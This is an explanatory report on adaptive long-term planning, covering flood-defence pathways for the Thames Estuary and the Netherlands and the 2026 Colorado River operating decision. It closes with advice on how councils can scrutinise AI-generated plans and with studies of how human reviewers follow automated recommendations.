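Planners often draw this as a metro map, with sea-level rise along the bottom and a line for each measure. Here the line for the present walls runs from today's level to 30 cm. Before it ends, the council must switch to the higher walls, which last until 70 cm, or to the storm barrier, which lasts until 150 cm. From the higher walls it can switch to the barrier or directly to the dam. That gives three routes to the edge of the map at 300 cm: higher walls, then barrier, then dam; higher walls, then dam; or barrier, then dam.

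The engineers add dates only after they have drawn the rest of the map. The present walls last 60 years if the sea rises by 5 mm a year, and 20 years if it rises by 15 mm a year. A new climate forecast changes only the dates.

The dates help the council choose its first step. The barrier takes 25 years, so if the council starts with it and the sea rises by 15 mm a year, the city will spend five years behind inadequate walls. Raising the walls is the safer start because it takes ten years and still allows the council to build either the barrier or the dam later. The council might then name the barrier as its preferred next step and keep the dam in reserve, because the barrier would let ships pass freely on most days.

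Finally, the council chooses a signpost, in this case average sea level, and a trigger for starting the next step. The trigger has to come well before the tipping point:

trigger = tipping point − (rate of rise × years needed to notice, decide and build)

The higher walls reach their limit at 70 cm of sea-level rise, and the council must start on the barrier 25 years earlier to have it ready in time. That means starting at 57.5 cm if the sea rises by 5 mm a year (70 − 0.5 × 25), but at 32.5 cm if it rises by 15 mm a year (70 − 1.5 × 25). The trigger therefore depends on a forecast of how fast the sea will rise, although the tipping point of 70 cm does not.

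### The Thames Estuary

London and its estuary rely on 330 km of walls and embankments, nine major barriers and gates, and more than 400 smaller structures. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for adapting these defences. The agency assumed about 90 cm of sea-level rise by the end of the century and considered an extreme case in which the highest water levels would rise by 2.7 metres.

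The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven long-term options. Two would upgrade the Thames Barrier, which closes against storm tides, and one of these would also let flood water spill into four areas of marsh. Two more would put a new barrier downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The remaining three would each give one of these sites a second set of gates, with locks for ships. The agency can't justify the cost of those three on current projections, but expects to need a barrier of that kind by 2120 whichever option it picks first.

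As the water rises, storm tides will eventually exceed what the present barrier can hold back, which the agency expects to happen around 2070. Before then, the agency will have to close the barrier more and more often. Frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, so the barrier may become less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave it open on more tides.

The signposts include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier operations, the number of people and homes at risk, erosion and wildlife habitat. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials review them every five years and update the plan every ten. The 2021 review found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated in recent decades. Most defences were still in good condition, but they were deteriorating faster because of climate change.

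The update followed in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives these changes:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the long-term option | By 2050 | By 2040 |
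| Options in contention | Two favourites | All of them |

The chosen option has to be working by 2070. The agency also states that if projections change, it may move the deadlines but will not change the heights of the defences. Like the pathways map, this separates conditions from dates, so a landowner can design a wall now without knowing exactly when the sea will reach it.

In August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to an online collection, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). It plans to reassess all the long-term options by 2030.

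### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Dutch programme began in 2010 and covers flood safety, fresh water and land use nationwide. A delta commissioner advises the cabinet. Every six years, national and local governments review the programme's main decisions and regional strategies.

Much of the evidence on sea level in the latest review came from a six-year research programme that ended in 2026. Its researchers tested the country's main water system against fixed rises of between half a metre and five metres, regardless of when they might occur. The minister explains in a letter to parliament, *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), that this approach was chosen in 2019 because climate scenarios change regularly. Scientists have since started revising the emissions scenarios, which may change when the sea is expected to reach some levels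 but doesn't affect the findings on what happens at each level.

| Sea-level rise | What the Dutch have to deal with |
|---|---|
| From 0.4 m | Pumps must replace drainage by gravity at IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast |
| From 0.6 m | The present storm surge barriers close more often, which disrupts shipping |
| About 0.7 m | The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam and the Eastern Scheldt barrier reach the end of their lives (expected 2070–2100) |
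| From 0.8 to 1 m | Pumps must replace drainage by gravity at the Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates the IJsselmeer lake from the sea |
| 1 m | 60% of the main flood defences, over 2,100 km, must be higher and wider than in 2050 |
| At least 3 m | The present approach to flood safety still works technically |

Officials can use these thresholds to see which part of the system will need attention first. The pumps at IJmuiden reach their limit long before the dikes do, so a single tipping point for Dutch flood defence as a whole would have hidden the most urgent problem.

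The programme's first six-yearly review appeared in 2020 under a title that translates roughly as "Staying on course for a climate-proof Netherlands" (Deltaprogramma, 2020). The second appeared in September 2026, after a summer of severe drought, and reached the opposite conclusion. Carrying on as before is "no option", according to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026). Even so, the outline of next year's programme keeps much of the old course (Deltaprogramma, 2026).

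| | Kept | Added or stepped up |
|---|---|---|
| Flood safety | Dike strengthening and adding sand to the coast | Preparations to replace the Maeslant barrier; land reserved along rivers; large new pumps |
| Fresh water | Regional storage and saving water | A larger reserve in the IJsselmeer, in steps; targets for water availability; acceptance that some areas will become saltier |
| Land use | Local stress tests and discussions of risk | Climate adaptation in planning policy, with measurable goals and long-term funding |

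The programme still aims to give everyone behind the dikes a basic level of protection by 2050. The delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, has called for water spending to rise from about 1% of national output, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2% (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*).

The minister had sounded calmer in a letter in June, writing that the present flood defences could work for a long time, given enough space, sand, money and staff, and that sea-level rise need not force a change of strategy this century. The two positions are mostly compatible, because the letter was about keeping the sea out while the review also covered drought, rivers and farming. They differ more on why the Maeslant barrier needs replacing. The minister cited its age, while the commissioner stressed in the announcement that the climate is changing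 faster than expected. For either reason, the next step is to start preparing now.

### Did monitoring change any decisions?

Monitoring on the Thames helped lead the agency to bring two major deadlines forward by ten and fifteen years in April 2023, a little over two years after it published the 2021 review. It is hard to say how much of this change came from measurements in the estuary, because the agency sets its deadlines using national climate projections as well as the observed rate of sea-level rise, and new projections alone might have moved them.

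The agency seems to have brought forward the deadline for choosing a barrier less because of sea level than because of experience with how long projects take. It says that planning and approval need time before construction starts. If the barrier is finished in 2070, the change extends the time between decision and operation from 20 years to 30. The agency similarly lengthened the planning period for the downstream walls after partners asked it to set out the steps they would have to take. A regular review can therefore correct mistakes about people and procedures that tide gauges would not detect.

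The Dutch reviews are good evidence that the process can lead to a change of plan. An institution that only wanted to protect its existing plan would be unlikely to have told the cabinet in 2026 that the plan was no longer good enough. But many of the new items are preparations for later decisions. Deltaprogramma has introduced a "development agenda" for large choices that nobody can make yet, and a research agenda to support it.

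Neither Britain nor the Netherlands has yet reached the hardest decision in its plan. The British have not chosen a barrier, and the Dutch have not decided how to replace theirs. The record so far suggests that governments will revise dates and start preparations when the evidence changes. It doesn't show that they will pay for a multi-billion project on time. It also can't show that an adaptive plan protects people better than a fixed one would have, because nobody can observe the same river under a fixed plan.

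### Signals that arrive too late

The main technical danger is that the sea will start rising faster after the council has set its trigger. Suppose the council expects the sea to rise by 5 mm a year and plans to start building the barrier when it has risen by 57.5 cm. If the sea then rises by 15 mm a year, it will be 95 cm higher than today when the barrier is ready. The walls can cope with a rise of only 70 cm, so the city will have been inadequately protected for about 17 years. A trigger of 32.5 cm avoids this, but if the sea keeps rising by 5 mm a year, the barrier will be ready 50 years before anyone needs it.

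In ENW's *Eindrapport Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026), the Dutch government's flood safety experts asked whether physical signs would show in advance that sea-level rise was about to exceed the standard scenarios, for example if a major Atlantic current shut down, and how much time would then remain to adapt. Nobody has a firm answer. The experts also pointed out that the most extreme scenarios stem from poor knowledge of the Antarctic ice sheet.

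Planners can monitor the causes of sea-level rise as well as the water level. The Dutch ministry is continuing research on Antarctic melting and Atlantic circulation, which might give warning before tide gauges do. A more dependable approach is to shorten the time between the trigger and the finished work. If the city completes the design, permits and land purchase in advance, the barrier might take 10 years from the trigger instead of 25. The council could then start at 55 cm and be ready even if the sea were rising by 15 mm a year. If it were rising by 5 mm a year, the barrier would be 20 years early instead of 50.

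Both governments are trying to do this by starting preparations decades ahead. Starting early works for ordinary delays and moderate acceleration in sea-level rise, but it would not be enough for a sudden rise beyond the range on the map. That is why the Dutch researchers included a five-metre case, which they consider very extreme.

### Triggers that nobody acts on

Officials can also see a signal in time and fail to respond. The clearest evidence is *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), a report by the Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, which found that almost three quarters of the fresh-water measures it examined from 2015 to 2021 had run late. The auditors concluded that delays were making measures more expensive and letting damage build up, and that the minister was giving too little direction. The Delta Programme replies that the measures it did complete made the 2026 drought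 considerably less harmful. That is plausible, but it comes from the people responsible for the programme and does not answer the criticism about delay.

A tipping point of 70 cm holds only if the storm surge barrier's gates close when they should. If they don't, the city can flood long before the sea reaches that level, so the condition of existing works has to be a signpost too. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026) reported that Rijkswaterstaat, the national water agency, rated the condition of the Dutch storm surge barriers as "moderate" for the first time in October 2026.

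Neither programme has a trigger that starts construction automatically. A review produces advice, and ministers, councils and landowners then have to act on it. Partners in the Thames plan told the Environment Agency that their responsibilities were unclear, so the 2023 update specifies who has to deliver each outcome. This correction is sensible, but it took eleven years, and naming the responsible bodies does not force them to find the money.

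If the trigger started construction automatically, a run of unusually high readings could lead the city to build a barrier it didn't need. It would be better for the trigger to set a deadline for the council to decide. The council could still wait, but it would have to vote to do so and give its reasons.

### The price of keeping land free

An option to build a barrier is useful only while the city still has land to build it on. The Environment Agency is looking at an area of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and another of 7 at Gravesend Reach, where demand for land is very high. Until it chooses an option, it will need rights to land for all of them, including some it will never use. Keeping all seven options open in 2023 therefore had a drawback, because homes, factories and wharves may have to go elsewhere for years to protect sites that the agency then releases.

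The planners reply that land becomes much more expensive to recover after people have built on it. ENW makes this argument for the area where the Dutch rivers meet the sea, and recommends considering whether to reserve land there before it is needed. The agency also intends to narrow its two areas of interest, which should reduce the cost.

Reserving a site is worthwhile if the city is likely enough to need it. Suppose that keeping the site empty costs the city $2 million a year in lost rent and taxes, or $60 million over 30 years. If buying the site back from future homeowners would cost an extra $300 million, the reservation pays for itself when the chance of needing the site is above 20%, ignoring interest. As in the stress test, people only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below that threshold. The same calculation can justify releasing land. ENW also wants better estimates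 of how much space future works will take, since a vague reservation can block far more building than necessary.

### What to demand of an AI system's plan

An AI system can easily add a line to any proposal about monitoring conditions and adapting as necessary. That line commits nobody to anything. ENW complained that the Dutch research report used words such as "greater" dozens of times without indicating whether it meant 1% or a factor of a hundred, and AI advice can have the same fault. In the city's water plan, the system recommended postponing the recycling plant until the 2050s. Before accepting that, the council should ask for answers as specific as the ones on the right:

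| What the council needs | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| A failure condition | "A much drier climate" | Water restrictions on more than 30 days a year |
| A monitored quantity | "Key climate indicators" | Spare supply in a dry year, as a percentage of demand, which the water department publishes annually |
| A person who must act | "Relevant stakeholders" | The director of the water department, who must bring the plant to a council vote within six months of the trigger |
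| Enough lead time | "In good time" | 12 years: three to confirm the trend, one to decide and eight to build |

The council can then check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose restrictions would exceed 30 days a year once spare supply fell to zero, and spare supply could plausibly shrink by one percentage point a year. With a lead time of 12 years, the trigger has to be at least 12%. If spare supply is 10% today, the city has already passed the trigger, and postponing the plant until the 2050s would be safe only if spare supply shrank more slowly. An engineer can check this in a few minutes without knowing how the AI system arrived at its plan.

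The lead time needs the most scrutiny, because the system may have taken it from construction schedules that leave out permits, objections and elections. The Environment Agency underestimated planning time in its own plan, even though it had far more local experience than an AI system is likely to have. The council should ask the system for the record of similar local projects and have its own staff add the missing steps.

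The water department should publish how far spare supply is from the trigger every year, even when the gap is large. If spare supply falls from 20% to 17% and then to 14%, residents and council members can tell that a vote is approaching and start debating the plant while there is still time to build it.

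## What did the Colorado River decision of 2026 show?

British and Dutch flood planners have not yet had to make their largest decisions, but the US Bureau of Reclamation needed new operating rules for the Colorado River by 1 October 2026. It stress-tested its options with methods for decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) and published the results. It then had to choose while seven states disagreed about who should lose water. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) lists David Palumbo, a deputy commissioner at the bureau, as the recommending official. Because officials made the recommendation, not an AI system, any lessons for AI advice are inferences.

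### A shrinking river and expiring rules

About 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland depend on the Colorado River. Glen Canyon Dam holds back Lake Powell, and Hoover Dam, further downstream, holds back Lake Mead. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming make up the Upper Basin, where most of the water originates. Arizona, California and Nevada make up the Lower Basin. A 1922 compact divides the river between the two groups of states, and they disagree about what it requires when there isn't enough water.

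The rules for running the two reservoirs date from 2007 and expire in 2026. The federal government began looking for replacements in 2022, but the states never agreed on long-term rules. The winter of 2025–26 brought record-low snowpack, and both lakes fell to record lows in August. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), the two lakes together hold less water than at any time since before Lake Powell began filling in 1963.

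The bureau already had some experience with Robust Decision Making. RAND introduced the method into the bureau's long-term planning during the Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study of 2012 (the Basin Study). The bureau later paid for research that applied similar methods to the two reservoirs. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes the new analysis as the first in the basin to use DMDU for an actual decision while evaluating many resources, such as hydropower, fish and air quality.

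### Why the bureau declined to give odds

In earlier planning, analysts ran a model of the reservoirs through a set of possible river flows and calculated the percentage of runs in which a lake fell too low. They treated that percentage as the risk, but it depends heavily on the set of flows. A set that resembles the past thirty years produces a different percentage from one in which flows keep declining, and scientists don't agree on which set to use.

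The Bureau of Reclamation began investing heavily in flow prediction in 2004 but saw only limited improvement. In *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead*, which it issued in January 2026 as a draft environmental impact statement, the bureau wrote that its earlier probabilistic projections had not conveyed the real risks and had contributed to insufficient protection against the drought.

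Agencies rarely admit this about their own forecasts. Researchers found a similar problem in Brazil, where optimistic forecasts left the reservoirs too low. The agency's admission is good evidence against relying on one set of probabilities for this river, but it is not evidence for robust satisficing in particular.

### From 400 rivers to 1,200 futures

Without agreed odds for the river's future flows, the Bureau of Reclamation needed to consider a wide range of possible flows. It assembled 400 sequences of yearly flows from five sources, described in its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026).

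| Source | Basis | Sequences used |
|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | Recorded flows from 1988 to 2023, starting from a different year each time | All 36 |
| CMIP5-LOCA | Climate models, half with moderate emissions and half with high emissions | All 64 |
| Drying with Variability | Flows that decline as the climate warms and swing more widely between wet and dry | All 100 |
| Paleo Drought Resampled | Reconstructed flows from a drought in 1576–1600, reshuffled | 50 of 100 |
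| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | Flows from older climate models, arranged in wet and dry spells like those in the reconstructed record | 150 of 5,600 |

The bureau used the Kennard-Stone algorithm to fill the gaps left by the first three sources. Thirteen statistics describe each sequence, including its driest year, its wettest decade and its long-term average. The algorithm repeatedly adds the sequence that differs most from those already in the set. It picked 50 sequences from the old drought and then 150 from the last source.

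Before that final step, the bureau removed 996 of the 5,600 sequences because they were wetter than limits it had set, and it considered such high flows dubious. The choice is reasonable and the bureau states it openly, but the testers still used their own judgment to decide which futures to test.

In the 400 sequences, the river's average flow between 2027 and 2060 ranges from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres, enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot. These figures are for the natural flow at Lees Ferry, just below Glen Canyon Dam, which is an estimate of what the river would carry if nobody stored or used its water. The actual average was 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024, but only 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. More than a quarter of the sequences are drier than that recent average.

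The bureau reports results for 1,200 futures, but these include only 400 different sequences of river flow, because it ran each sequence from three starting reservoir levels. The bureau chose those levels for the draft before anyone knew how bad the winter would be. An overseer reading the results in August should have asked whether the lowest of the three was still low enough.

The algorithm deliberately picks unusual sequences, so the shares of futures in the results are not probabilities either. One plan kept Lake Powell above its critical level in 87% of futures. If the bureau had used all 100 old-drought sequences instead of 50, and the plan had failed in every additional one, the figure would have been 77%. The bureau asks readers to use the percentages to rank the plans, which is safer than treating them as chances of success.

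### Five plans and two lake levels

The draft compared five alternatives and recommended none. Quantities in the table are in millions of acre-feet a year. For comparison, the three Lower Basin states are normally entitled to 7.5 million.

| Alternative | Where it came from | Largest cut in the Lower Basin | Release from Lake Powell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | A legal requirement, based on practice before 2007 | 0.6 | 8.23 in most years |
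| Basic Coordination | The bureau, for use without new agreements | 1.48 | 7.0–9.5 |
| Supply Driven | Ideas from both groups of states | 2.1 | 4.7–12.0 |
| Enhanced Coordination | Tribes, federal agencies and others | 3.0 | 4.7–10.8 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | Conservation groups | 4.0 | 5.0–11.0 |

The cuts include an assumed share for Mexico. The Supply Driven plan sets releases mainly at 65% of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. One version of the plan shares cuts according to the priority of water rights, and the other shares them in proportion.

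The bureau defined each performance standard with a quantity, a threshold, a preferred direction and a frequency. For example, Lake Powell's level should stay above 3,500 feet in 100% of months. At 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity and low water may threaten the dam's equipment, so the standard leaves a ten-foot margin. The matching standard for Lake Mead is 975 feet, 25 feet above the danger level at Hoover Dam.

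The bureau measured robustness as the share of futures in which a plan meets the standard, partly because experts on each subject could then set their own thresholds. Setting these thresholds took three to six meetings for each resource and led to more than 100 analyses covering 17 resources.

The next table compares the plans on the two lake levels. The last two columns show how low the average flow over the first 20 years, in millions of acre-feet a year, would have to be before the lake would likely fall below the standard at least once.

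| Alternative | Futures in which Powell meets the standard | Futures in which Mead meets the standard | Powell likely to fail at or below | Mead likely to fail at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 20% | 25% | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Basic Coordination | 25% | 58% | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Supply Driven (priority) | 24% | 71% | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| Supply Driven (proportional) | 24% | 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 82% | 75% | 9.7 | 10.9 |
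| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87% | 79% | 9.0 | 10.2 |

The river's flow averaged 12.7 over the 20 years to 2025. If the next 20 years are similar, Lake Powell will probably fall below 3,500 feet under every plan except the last two. When reservoirs start low, Basic Coordination and Supply Driven are likely to fail at Lake Powell within five years if flows average 11.3 or less. The average for the five years to 2025 was 11.1.

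The bureau found these thresholds with scenario discovery, applying the PRIM algorithm to one flow statistic at a time instead of several together. This loses some detail, but anyone can compare the resulting thresholds with the river's records. For example, under the Supply Driven plan, Lake Powell is likely to fall too low if flows average less than 11.9 over a ten-year drought. They averaged 11.8 from 2012 to 2021. Readers can therefore see that the plan would probably not keep the lake high enough if those flows recurred, even without a probability for the 2040s.

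The bureau also divided the futures by their average flow from 2027 to 2046:

| Flow category (million acre-feet a year) | How the plans did |
|---|---|
| Average (12–14) | No Action did clearly worse than the others at protecting the reservoirs |
| Dry (10–12) | Lake Powell fell below 3,500 feet far more often under Basic Coordination and Supply Driven than under the two plans with the largest cuts |
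| Critically dry (below 10) | Lake Powell was critically low in over 60% of months under Basic Coordination and Supply Driven. Lake Mead was below 975 feet in over half of months even under the two plans with the largest cuts |

The two plans that protect the lakes best do so by delivering much less water. The analysis shows this trade-off clearly, but someone still has to decide how much hardship in Phoenix or Las Vegas to accept for higher lake levels.

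### Letting the public design plans

In November 2023 the bureau and a company called Virga Labs opened a website where anyone could design operating rules for the river. Users choose how Lower Basin cuts and releases from Lake Powell should work, and cloud computers simulate those rules under thousands of possible futures. Users then set their own standards, and the site calculates how robust the rules are and when they fail. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies.

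Some of this work reached the final list. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the website played a major role in shaping the Maximum Operational Flexibility plan. It also helped the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service set the goals behind Lake Powell's operations in Enhanced Coordination.

The website also included hundreds of ready-made strategies. The bureau does not explain in its overview how it produced them. A search algorithm could plausibly have generated some, because the bureau has funded research on searching for robust ways to run Lake Mead. But the bureau credits the five alternatives to its own staff, the states, tribes, agencies and conservation groups. The machine-learning algorithm it describes, PRIM, looked for conditions in which plans fail and did not design any plans.

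People who distrust the list can use the website to add to it and test their own ideas on the same model. This would be just as useful if an AI system had supplied the list. The website didn't bring the states to an agreement, though.

### What the critics objected to

The draft drew 18,127 submissions, most of them form letters, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. Many critics liked the method. In comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition of conservation groups called the draft an important step forward because it tested plans in a hotter, drier basin. A group of Colorado River specialists also praised the draft's treatment of uncertainty, but made three objections to how the bureau had used it.

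They first objected that every alternative performs unacceptably in critically dry periods, which the bureau's coordinator had acknowledged at a public meeting in January. They wanted at least one plan that would work in dry conditions and one for critically dry conditions, even though there might be no political consensus for cutting water use that far. The Colorado River District (2026), a water agency in western Colorado, also asked for rules that work in all conditions, including critically dry ones.

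The bureau's results support this objection. The draft identified the conditions in which the plans fail but did little to revise the plans and test them again. The bureau warned that even very large cuts might not stabilise the lakes, but it tested no cut above 4 million acre-feet, so readers couldn't tell whether 5 million would have been enough. Cuts that large might be politically impossible, but by testing them the bureau could have shown the states what they were choosing to avoid.

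The specialists also wanted the analysis to centre on dry futures. They pointed out that half of the years since 2000 had been dry or critically dry, and that flows from 2020 to 2025 averaged only 10.8 million acre-feet. The bureau's 20-year average of 12.7 million puts the same river in the "average" category. Both figures are correct, but they cover different numbers of years. In effect, the specialists were judging probability by treating the recent past as a better guide than the longer record. Because the bureau reported each flow category separately, readers who agree with them can look at the dry results.

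Their third objection was that the model assumed too much future water use in the Upper Basin, about 40 to 50% above recent levels. None of the plans forces the Upper Basin to use less, so assuming high use there puts more of the burden on the Lower Basin. The specialists conceded that this didn't appear to affect the main results in dry years much. Still, the 1,200 futures vary only the river's flow and the starting levels, and Reed and Herman found in their North Carolina work that growth in demand mattered more than the water cycle.

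The final statement of July 2026 meets some of these objections. Its preferred plan allows much larger cuts than Basic Coordination, and the Bureau of Reclamation describes in more detail what would happen in 2027 and 2028, which the specialists had also asked for. On Upper Basin demand, the bureau includes a separate analysis of other assumptions about use, but the draft already had one, which the specialists had cited in their objection. Upper Basin water contributions remain voluntary, and the bureau still warns that cuts may not be enough to stabilise the lakes in a critically dry future.

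### The ten-year framework

On 21 August 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, signed the decision. It sets a framework for 2027 to 2036, within which the government will normally write new operating rules every two years. If the states reach an agreement, the rules can last longer. The final statement gives the limits within which each set of rules must fall:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Cuts to the Lower Basin states | Up to 3 million acre-feet a year |
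| Releases from Lake Powell | 5 to 12 million acre-feet a year |
| Upper Basin contributions | Voluntary, up to 200,000 acre-feet a year |
| Lake Powell projected to fall below 3,500 feet | Officials consult on further action |
| Lake Mead projected to fall below 1,000 feet | Officials consult on further cuts |

The last two rows list signposts with triggers, like those in the flood plans. These triggers start a consultation rather than a cut, so they have the same weakness as the British and Dutch triggers.

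The first set of rules cuts the Lower Basin's share by 2.5 million acre-feet over two years, according to WyoFile's *Burgum OKs Colorado River plan sparing cuts to Wyoming water use*. That is about a sixth of the three states' normal entitlement. The Upper Basin faces no ordered cuts, although Wyoming's state engineer said the state's users already lose a lot of water in dry years because the rivers run low. Nevada could lose up to 213,556 acre-feet of its yearly 300,000, or 71%, according to Heath's *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (2026).

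The framework is harder to stress-test than the five original plans because it doesn't specify how anyone will run the dams after 2028. The bureau therefore modelled a "Representative Preferred Alternative", an invented set of rules within the framework's limits. Any robustness score applies only to those rules, and a future secretary could pick much weaker ones that the framework still allows. If an AI system recommended such a framework, the overseer should ask it how it would choose the rules in a given year, and should also test the weakest rules allowed.

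### The states go to court

The four Upper Basin governors cautiously welcomed the plan. They said in a statement, reported in KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026), that they were encouraged that the new rules would better reflect the existing water supply. The Colorado River District's general manager, quoted in The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years*, complained that the framework did not provide enough certainty.

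Nevada sued three days after the decision. It asked a federal judge to block the framework, arguing that a flawed review and analysis threatened to put the shortages on the three Lower Basin states (Law360, *Nevada Challenges Feds' Plan For Colorado River Shortages*). Arizona's water department asked to join the case in October (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). Later that month the Central Arizona Project, which supplies the most populated parts of the state, also asked to join, while still negotiating with California and Nevada over a deal to last through 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*). In early November the federal government asked for more time to respond to Arizona (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

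The lawsuits don't show that the stress test was poor. The dispute is partly about the analysis, but much of it is about what the 1922 compact requires, which better forecasts would not resolve. In its comments on the draft, the Arizona Department of Water Resources argued that none of the five alternatives complied with the compact, which it said requires the Upper Basin to deliver certain quantities of water to the Lower Basin.

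The specialists had predicted lawsuits whichever plan the government chose, so they argued that it should use its powers as broadly as possible so the river could still be managed while the courts decided. The final framework partly takes this approach.

### What the three rules would have recommended

To choose the plan with the highest expected value, the bureau would have needed odds for the river's flow and a price for each kind of loss, including empty reservoirs, dry fields and lost electricity. It had neither. But the thresholds make the problem smaller. If the 20-year average flow is above 9.7 and no higher than 13.1 million acre-feet, Lake Powell is likely to fall too low under Basic Coordination but not under Enhanced Coordination. The larger cuts are then worth making, as far as Lake Powell is concerned, if:

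chance of a flow in that range × damage avoided > extra cost of the larger cuts

Suppose, with invented figures, that the larger cuts cost an extra $5 billion and would avoid $20 billion in damage. They pay for themselves if the chance of that damage is above 25%. The recent average of 12.7 lies inside the range, so even someone who expects the river to stay as it is could favour the larger cuts. The choice depends more on what the cuts would cost than on an exact forecast. The specialists complained that the draft hardly analysed the economic effects on cities and industry, so an optimizer would have most lacked information about those costs.

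Robust satisficing gives a clearer answer on the two lake levels. It would recommend Maximum Operational Flexibility or Enhanced Coordination, the two plans with the largest cuts. Maximum Operational Flexibility meets the Powell standard in 87% of futures and the Mead standard in 79%, so it must meet both in at least 66% (87 + 79 − 100). By the same calculation, Enhanced Coordination meets both in at least 57%. No other plan can meet both in more than 25%.

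That recommendation could change if the overseer also set a limit on cuts. If losing more than 2 million acre-feet in a year counts as a failure, both leading plans fail whenever the reservoirs run low enough to require such a cut, and perhaps no plan passes in most futures. The results also assume that the government can carry out each plan. The bureau designed Basic Coordination to work without new agreements, but parts of the other plans might need them, or new legal powers. The 1,200 futures include many kinds of drought but no court rulings that block a plan, so an AI system that ranked the plans by robustness alone would have missed this risk too.

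The government's choice is closest to the third rule, keeping the plan reversible. Two-year rules let officials respond to the next few winters and leave room for an agreement among the states. The framework's environmental review also covers a wide range of operations until 2036, so officials should be able to tighten the rules without another three-year review. This is the same idea as getting the permits for a flood barrier before anyone needs it.

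### Did the short rules keep options open?

Rules that are easy to change keep a reservoir plan reversible only if enough water stays in storage to give later officials a choice. Officials can cancel a cut next year if heavy snow arrives, but they can't recover water that cities and farms have already used. On this view, the most reversible plan would make larger cuts now and relax them if the lakes recover.

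The first set of rules doesn't do that. Its cuts average 1.25 million acre-feet a year, close to the maximum under Basic Coordination, unless the lakes approach critical levels and officials order more. If the government had used the full 3 million a year that the framework allows, the reservoirs could have held up to 3.5 million acre-feet more after two years, ignoring evaporation. That would have been a large addition, because the specialists estimated in February that only 6.1 million acre-feet in the two lakes was realistically accessible.

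There is a good case for the smaller cut. Cutting 3 million acre-feet would have taken 40% of the Lower Basin states' normal entitlement with very little warning. Some of the damage would have been permanent, because a farmer who loses an orchard can't get it back when the rain returns. A larger cut might also have ended the negotiations over a voluntary deal, which is one of the options the short rules are supposed to protect.

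On balance, the decision kept the legal options open, but it put off some of the hardest cuts and left the physical options dependent on snowfall. Two wet winters would make it look wise without proving that it was, just as good rains in Brazil hid the bias in forecasts there. If the winters are dry, the government will have to write the rules for 2029 with less water in the lakes and fewer ways to avoid a large cut.

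## Can human reviewers apply these rules, and what does the law ask of them?

Whichever rule a council prefers, someone has to notice when a forecast is too confident or a supposedly reversible first step can't be undone. Many governments assume that an official who reviews an AI system's output will notice these problems. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require such review and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies require.

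Green argues that requiring human review can do harm, because it can make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when things go wrong. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the job and that the planned human review works before adopting it, and the public would then have a say. Experiments support much of Green's argument, although reviewers do better in some settings than others.

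### How often reviewers follow bad advice

Automation bias is psychologists' term for over-reliance on automated advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for it among about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals followed the advice 55% of the time with both systems.

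The reviewers rejected almost half of the advice, so they weren't simply rubber-stamping it. But they rejected fair advice as often as discriminatory advice, so their review didn't prevent the discrimination. Switching to the fair AI system did more. It reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so a reviewer can recognise that a recommendation is unfair and still accept it.

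Army cadets did better on a simpler task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then usually got advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

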